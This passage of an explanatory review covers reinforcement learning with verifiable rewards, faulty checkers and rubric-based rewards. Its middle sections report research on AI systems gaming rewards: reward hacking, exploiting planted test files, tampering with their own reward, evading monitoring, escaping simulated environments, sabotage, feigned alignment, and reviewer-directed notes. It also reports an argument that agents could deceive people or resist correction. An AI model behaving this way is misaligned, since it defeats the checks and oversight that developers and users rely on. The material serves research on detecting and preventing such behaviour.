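Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. Implementations usually compute this ratio for each token. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing these probabilities. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there is no further benefit in making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely, or a wrong one less than 0.8 times as likely. The last term is the KL penalty, but DeepSeek kept it very weak and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could therefore move a long way from the base model, which would have been dangerous if the reward had come from a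 preference model.

DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step, with 16 answers to each. Other researchers have since modified the algorithm. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists several variants, including Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias toward longer answers, and GSPO, which computes the probability ratio for whole responses. Computing the ratio this way prevents a kind of collapse in models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks.

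### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

AlphaZero started from random play and discovered strategies that no person had taught it. A language model starts out already knowing a lot, so a higher score could mean that it has learned to solve new problems or that it solves familiar ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two using pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

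Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages about 96%, while the trained model averages 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

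Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another run, as training continued, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell steadily with 256 attempts.

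With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a guess would have to pass every test.

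Two further analyses suggest that the base model could already produce the solutions. On the 2024 AIME, it could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this test used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. These findings are compatible with DeepSeek's own account, which is that its base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and so could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

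The measure has limits, because with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct proof. There is therefore no clear line between the problems a base model can solve and those it can't. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in two, most people would say it had learned something. Yue and colleagues studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result. They suggest that current methods explore too little of the enormous space of possible texts, and that tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce experience that is new to the model.

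Later studies have both challenged and supported Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites some in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of solvable problems, and others in which RLVR looked better when the measure took account of the reasoning as well as the answer. In the paper's own experiments on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The paper also tested a procedure that finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continues with GRPO. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result shows that reinforcement learning can build on new ways of solving problems once the model has seen them.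 But these came from the teacher's demonstrations, which supports Yue and colleagues on what the checker alone provides.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of trained models and reached a similar conclusion for arithmetic. Training changed which outputs the models produced but left their internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that ordinary RLVR helps models of this size use their existing abilities better rather than giving them new ones. This is still very useful, because having a correct answer somewhere among 256 attempts helps only someone who can recognise it.

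### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly strengthens what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

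The gain from random rewards depended on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, notes that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. It describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. With random rewards, updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel on average. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper clipping limit of 1.2 times its current probability, since that would take it above 1. Clipping therefore blocks some updates that would lower this token's probability but none that would raise it. For a token with a probability of 0.05, it can block updates in both directions. The net effect favours whatever the model already tends to do. One of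 Qwen2.5-Math's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code, which is associated with correct answers.

A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes contamination and cannot confirm it.

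*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the first explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal. It doubts that the second is enough, because it found gains in models outside the Qwen family too. It argues that the effect of random rewards depends on how good the model already is, since a strong model writes few wrong answers and random rewards therefore rarely reinforce one.

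Part of the gain may be a measurement artefact. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and similar papers with official figures and independent evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a good prompt, which requires no training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. So changing the prompt alone could produce a gain close to that from training on random rewards.

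In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test that avoids contamination by using freshly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its main training on web text and the other shortly afterwards, when training on a more selective mixture of text had begun. They trained both on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

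| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference. Leaked test problems cannot explain all of it either. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates sometimes strengthen a skill the model already has but seldom uses. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%.

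The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. One run reached 80%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points, and nobody could have picked out the best run without checking its answers. Correct rewards can also help where random ones do little, as happened with versions of OLMo-2 saved late in its main training.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Even so, a higher score on an old benchmark with one model family is weak evidence that a new checker works. A better test would use problems written after the models' training data was collected, at least two model families, and a comparison run with random rewards.

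## When does a checker reward something other than what was wanted?

Suppose the robot's script tests only whether the robot has reached the door. Routes A and B both score 1, so the reward cannot teach the robot to avoid the rug. In practice, the reward favours crossing the rug, because a robot that moves at random finds route A 16 times as often as route B and so gets 16 times as many rewards for it.

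The script's verdicts are all correct, since the robot is at the door, but it does not check everything that was wanted. Other checkers give wrong verdicts. A script that requires the robot to stand exactly in the centre of the doorway will give a false negative, meaning it rejects correct work, when a good run ends a few centimetres to one side. A script that detects steps on the rug with a pressure sensor will give a false positive, meaning it accepts incorrect work, if the robot creeps across and the sensor misses its light steps.

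A false negative wastes a good attempt. False positives and omissions reward bad attempts, and a policy can learn to make more of those.

### Error rates of answer checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a stored one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on one difficult set of problems. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60%. Most failures occurred when the two answers were equivalent but written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

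Small choices in a checker's software can affect whether it accepts a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit that rewrote stored answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Rules can also produce false positives. The audit found one checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

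A language model used as a checker can accept equivalent answers that no rule covers, but it often accepts wrong ones too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 answers to competition problems. The rules rejected 52 correct answers, including 0.028672 where the stored answer was 448/15625, and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. By contrast, a reward model cited in *Checking the Checkers* accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

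### Audits of software tests

The most thorough audits of software tests cover benchmarks, which measure finished models. Benchmark tests closely resemble the tests that supply rewards in training, because both run a model's code and return pass or fail.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

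The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and some of the other 362 tasks may also be flawed. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, its audit was likely to find tests that reject correct work and to miss tests that accept incorrect work. Another study in *Checking the Checkers* searched for changes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled.

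OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after auditing its 731 public tasks (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 27.4%. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers listed as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents' review in 4.1%. Missing tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, which fail solutions that someone can then inspect.

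Agents that work in a terminal have more ways to pass without doing the task, because they can run commands and change files. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers told three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks, without showing them the checkers' code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0.

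Training environments have similar faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a spring 2026 review, the company flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

A checker can also apply its test perfectly and still reward answers that don't serve the purpose of the task. *Checking the Checkers* describes logic puzzles in which a model must find a general rule. The checker tested only whether the model's rule gave the right label to each example. Some trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

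### Training with random errors

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of $J = 0.6$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference affects the direction of learning. The policy still moves toward correct answers, but the signal is about 60% as strong as with a perfect checker, though dividing by the standard deviation changes this somewhat. At $J = 0$ the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average.

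Experiments broadly agree with this theory. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with accurate rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Even reversals that only slow learning can lower the final score if training stops before the policy has caught up.

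*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both of the checker's error rates while training a model on code. The model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50% the checker's verdicts are random, so the model cannot have reached 0.781 by learning from them which programs were correct. Its initial ability and a separate penalty for bad formatting may account for much of that score. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

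Researchers disagree about which kind of random error does more harm. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, training with mostly false positives ended at 14.6 points, and training with mostly false negatives at the same $J$ ended at 16.0. Training with accurate rewards ended at 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that its own comparisons do not establish that either kind is generally more important to avoid.

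### Errors that a policy can exploit

Real checkers often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems and uses a particular phrase in 2% of its answers, and the checker accepts every answer that contains the phrase. Only 2% of wrong answers pass at first, so $J$ is 0.98 and the checker looks excellent. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while other answers average 0.2. Training makes the phrase more common until nearly every answer contains it and nearly every wrong answer passes.

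Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to an accurate checker for sums of decimals. A model trained with the accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%.

A policy that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem properly. The policy that learned to begin with the other word wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. It was being rewarded for a way of answering that made correct arithmetic less likely.

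Another faulty checker accepted answers that were close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps almost every answer passed, and progress stopped because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. By contrast, a policy can adapt to some false negatives. When a checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the policy switched to another format and eventually did about as well as with the accurate checker.

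Policies also exploit checker faults that nobody introduced deliberately. Huang and colleagues first combined rules with a language model that reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned a model into a checker that was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it was not safer to train on. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while its true accuracy fell, because it had learned to submit meaningless symbols or long stretches of nonsense that the new checker accepted.

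A different model, which gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning, remained reliable throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in an answer can steer a checker's written reasoning toward the wrong verdict. They recommend using rules where they work well and adding a model that gives only a verdict elsewhere.

A loophole does harm only if the policy finds it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which weak software tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of planted exploit, and Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for them. A stronger policy, or one that has seen exploits before, may learn to use them much sooner. In another study, researchers fine-tuned six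 models on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### From hacking tasks to wider misbehaviour

A policy that learns to cheat on one kind of task may behave badly on others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to hack, through extra training documents or prompts, and then trained it on real coding environments from the company's production systems. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and pretend to share its developers' aims, though training had rewarded none of these. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

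Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment outside a company's production training. The title of their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests a more limited effect.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment closer to a full training run. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production environments that either had been hacked by a model during a real training run or had been found hackable by reviewers. They then tested the model in simulations, some of which drew on real incidents from that summer. Another language model simulated the results of every command, so nothing outside the test was at risk.

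Anthropic reports that the trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems, including some belonging to third parties, to get a high score. It would also tamper with its own reward, evade monitoring and give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model made no unauthorised attacks in the cybersecurity simulations.

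The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. But this gives little protection if a user or a test makes a harmful request look like a graded task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would help if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

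This pattern is narrower than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found, and nobody has established why. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may have treated hacking as part of passing its training, so it had no reason to adopt a generally malicious character. In earlier work on emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code did not become broadly malicious if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

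The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the training caused the change. It doesn't show how much hacking is needed to cause it, because Qi and colleagues deliberately collected environments with known faults. Anthropic says its production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, and attributes much of the difference to its work repairing environments. Those models also differed from the experimental one in other ways, so this second comparison cannot isolate the effect of the repairs.

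Models that reason about their graders are also harder to test, because they might pass a test only because they recognise what it measures. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it reasons about its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reasoned about their graders without special prompting.

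### Repairing the environments

The most direct remedy is to fix the checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that changing a set of graders for agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In the study of weak software tests, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. Repairs rarely end the problem, because one task can have several loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* therefore proposes that a model attack each checker again after every repair, while researchers confirm that legitimate solutions still pass.

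A large company may have too many environments to check this way. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after the model began addressing notes to a reviewer, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add too many disclaimers because this earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, the company stopped changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the system and recheck the environments. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

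Occasional use of an accurate checker only partly makes up for a faulty one. *Checking the Checkers* notes that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an accurate checker every tenth step allowed policies stuck on a plateau to recover. Preventing a collapse required an accurate check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker.

### Planted exploits

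Developers also need to know how often a model hacks, and searching transcripts for hacks is slow and unreliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant an exploit and have a program record every use of it. For example, they hide the solution to a word game in a file and log whether the model opens it. Across 21 games and 12 models, the average hacking rate was 17.2%. Models generally hacked more in harder games, and a model that had hacked once usually did so again in later games.

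Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and varied what the prompt said about it. For two of the five models, the table gives the share of tasks in which the model opened the planted files.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
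| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a particular loophole could close it. This warning reduced hacking in four of the five models but did not eliminate it.

These rates include some behaviour that is not clearly dishonest. A note in the folder explained the files' purpose but did not plainly forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The rates also exclude exploits the researchers did not plant. Four of the models hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks on another benchmark, whose tests contradicted the instructions, but at most 2% of the tasks on a third benchmark. A low rate on one kind of exploit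 is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Planted exploits could also give an early warning during training. EleutherAI proposes adding some easily hacked problems to a policy's regular tests so that developers can see when hacking begins, but it has not yet reported how well this works.

### Changing the training prompt

Another approach is to accept that some hacking will happen and try to keep it from leading to broader misalignment. Inoculation prompting does this by stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained this way still learned to hack but did not become misaligned more broadly. A plausible explanation is that, because the hacking was permitted, training did not teach the models to break rules in general.

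The permission may have to be in the prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to convey the same idea with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. However, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to hack could raise or lower how often it did so.

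Inoculation does not improve the reward. A policy that passes the check by cheating hasn't learned to do the task, even if it behaves well elsewhere.

### Rewards from real-world consequences

All these remedies keep a checker that somebody wrote in advance. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should instead learn from measured consequences in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could take its reward from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one that teaches a language could use exam results. Silver and Sutton argue for this mainly because a person judging an untried plan cannot reward a good idea they don't recognise. They propose a learned reward function that chooses and combines the measurements according to what the user wants. The user would correct it with feedback when the results are unsatisfactory.

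Measuring consequences can reveal something the designer left out. If the robot's reward included the cost of cleaning the rug, route A would score worse even if the designer had forgotten to mention the rug.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that rewarding an agent for good measurements and approving feedback does not solve reward hacking, because the agent can also get both by deceiving or pressuring the people who supply them. Correcting the reward after each mistake works while the agent is too weak to interfere. A more capable agent could foresee that a correction would reduce its reward, and hide its behaviour or resist the change.

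The experiment by Qi and colleagues makes the first part of this objection more concrete, because their model would tamper with its own reward. It gives less support to the second part, because they found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current task. In the rug example, the robot could reduce the cleaning bill by going around the rug, or by hiding the stains from whoever orders the cleaning.

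## Can rubrics and model judges supply rewards where no checker exists?

A program can confirm that a sum is right, but no test suite exists for a legal memo, an essay or advice to a worried parent. A doctor could still list what good advice about a child's fever should do: name the warning signs, ask the child's age, and not suggest a dose before the child's weight is known. A rubric turns such a list into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, a language model judges whether the response meets it, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria met.

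Rubrics fall between preference models and verifiable rewards. Like a checker, a rubric has written criteria that anyone can read and change, but a neural network applies them, and a policy may learn to fool it, as it may with a preference model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. Rubrics can also catch errors that a checker misses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions some that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right.

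### The reward formula

Let $v_j$ be 1 if the judge decides that a response meets criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses the formula

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. If the fever rubric gives +5 for naming the warning signs, +3 for asking the child's age and −4 for suggesting a dose too early, the denominator is 8.

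| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Names the signs and asks the age | 8/8 = 1 |
| Names the signs only | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Names the signs and suggests a dose | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Suggests a dose only | −4/8 = −0.5 |

Gunjal's team avoided negative weights by rewording each fault as a positive criterion. "Does not suggest a dose" would then earn +4, and the two middle responses would score 9/12 and 5/12. This doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because the new score is always $(8r + 4)/12$, which only shifts and rescales the old score $r$.

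### From safety rules to rubrics

OpenAI developed an early version of this idea. When its annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference usually means collecting new labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead split the company's policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers fitted a weight to each estimate, using synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy, and added the weighted sum to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

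The researchers tuned the grader's prompts using just 518 responses labelled by people. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the trained model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. It was about as safe as the model trained on human labels but refused far fewer harmless requests. The method needed a capable grader, since the grader's accuracy on individual statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest.

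Mu and colleagues applied one set of statements to each type of response, whereas Gunjal and colleagues gave every prompt its own rubric. Two OpenAI models wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The researchers tried both the weighted sum and a looser method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The looser method worked best overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a judge that scored without a rubric.

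A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
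| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another four points. The HealthBench gain in the main comparison may partly reflect the policy learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because that model both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

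### Who writes the criteria

Experts' time is expensive, so *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used a small amount of it to build a rubric for a model judge. At the investment company Vanguard, specialists graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training a policy on the judge's scores, they checked that the judge, using these criteria, ranked queries as the specialists did. The resulting policy found relevant documents up to 6% more often than one trained on pass-or-fail rewards. Its reward also included an automatic search metric, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

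Models now write most large rubric collections. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced about 110,000 rubrics in three stages. Several models drafted criteria, each working from a sample response, and the drafts were then merged. Finally, a model compared two excellent responses and added criteria for what made them exceptional, because a strong policy learns nothing from a rubric that every good response satisfies. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each. When the researchers rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal's medical questions this way, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

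A third approach revises the criteria during training, as the policy's typical faults change. Shan and Shao (2026) describe several such systems in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They warn that when the rubric and policy change together, each can reinforce the other's errors, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

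In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They screened 52 language models as graders and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the law and finance questions of PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges. They graded the trained models and provided the standard for measuring each grader's accuracy.

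The table shows some of the results on the hard HealthBench questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which is high only if a grader marks as met most of the criteria that the references mark as met, and few others.

| Grader used in training | Agreement | 8-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
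| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement helped identify the weakest grader but did not reliably pick the best. One reason is that agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. Another is that GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a grader always credits a response with asking the child's age. Its agreement falls, but every response in the group gets the same 3/8 for that criterion, so the advantages depend only on the other criteria. That grader would not train the policy to ask about age, but its error would not mislead the policy about warning signs or doses. Agreement was also measured on a fixed set of responses, while the policy's responses change during training.

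Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all the test settings, Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than the reference judges, and policies trained with it scored one point below those trained with the best grader tested. Picking the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7%, but the resulting policies were 2.7 points behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the mixed set of easier and harder HealthBench questions. These figures cover grading fees only. Plesner and colleagues also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, which a developer choosing a grader in advance can't do.

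Some runs collapsed. For unknown reasons, policies graded by Qwen3 8B scored below the untrained model at all three sizes, even though this grader's agreement was moderate. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. The signed formula might have encouraged this, because an empty response scores zero, while a real attempt can score below zero if the grader wrongly finds several faults. Small policies generally had little margin for error. On the mixed HealthBench questions, only three of the 11 graders with completed runs raised the 1.7-billion-parameter policy above its untrained score.

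All four researchers list an affiliation with Handshake AI, a company that provides data for training AI models. Their reference judges are also models, which all agreed on 81.5% of criteria in one sample. Two human experts found no errors in Claude Opus's verdicts, but the check covered only 50 of them. The team did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between graders may be due to chance. It also never trained a policy with a reference judge, so the results don't show that a cheap grader matches one of these expensive judges.

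### Judges that reason and judges that see

Unlike a standard preference model, a generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often a critique followed by a score. It can work through a difficult criterion before scoring, and the designer can read its explanation, but generating the extra text costs money. When Plesner and colleagues screened graders on a small set of hard questions, a reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B matched Claude Opus on 75% of criteria, compared with 62% for the ordinary version, but cost about 15 times as much. Gemma 4 31B matched Claude Opus on 90% while writing very little, for less than a tenth of the reasoning version's cost. Another reasoning model failed to return a verdict on 99% of criteria.

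Reasoning also doesn't make a judge safe to train on. The same paper cites Liu and colleagues, who compared judges with and without reasoning and found that trained policies learned to exploit the judges' biases. Similarly, a policy fooled the reasoning answer checker that Huang and colleagues trained.

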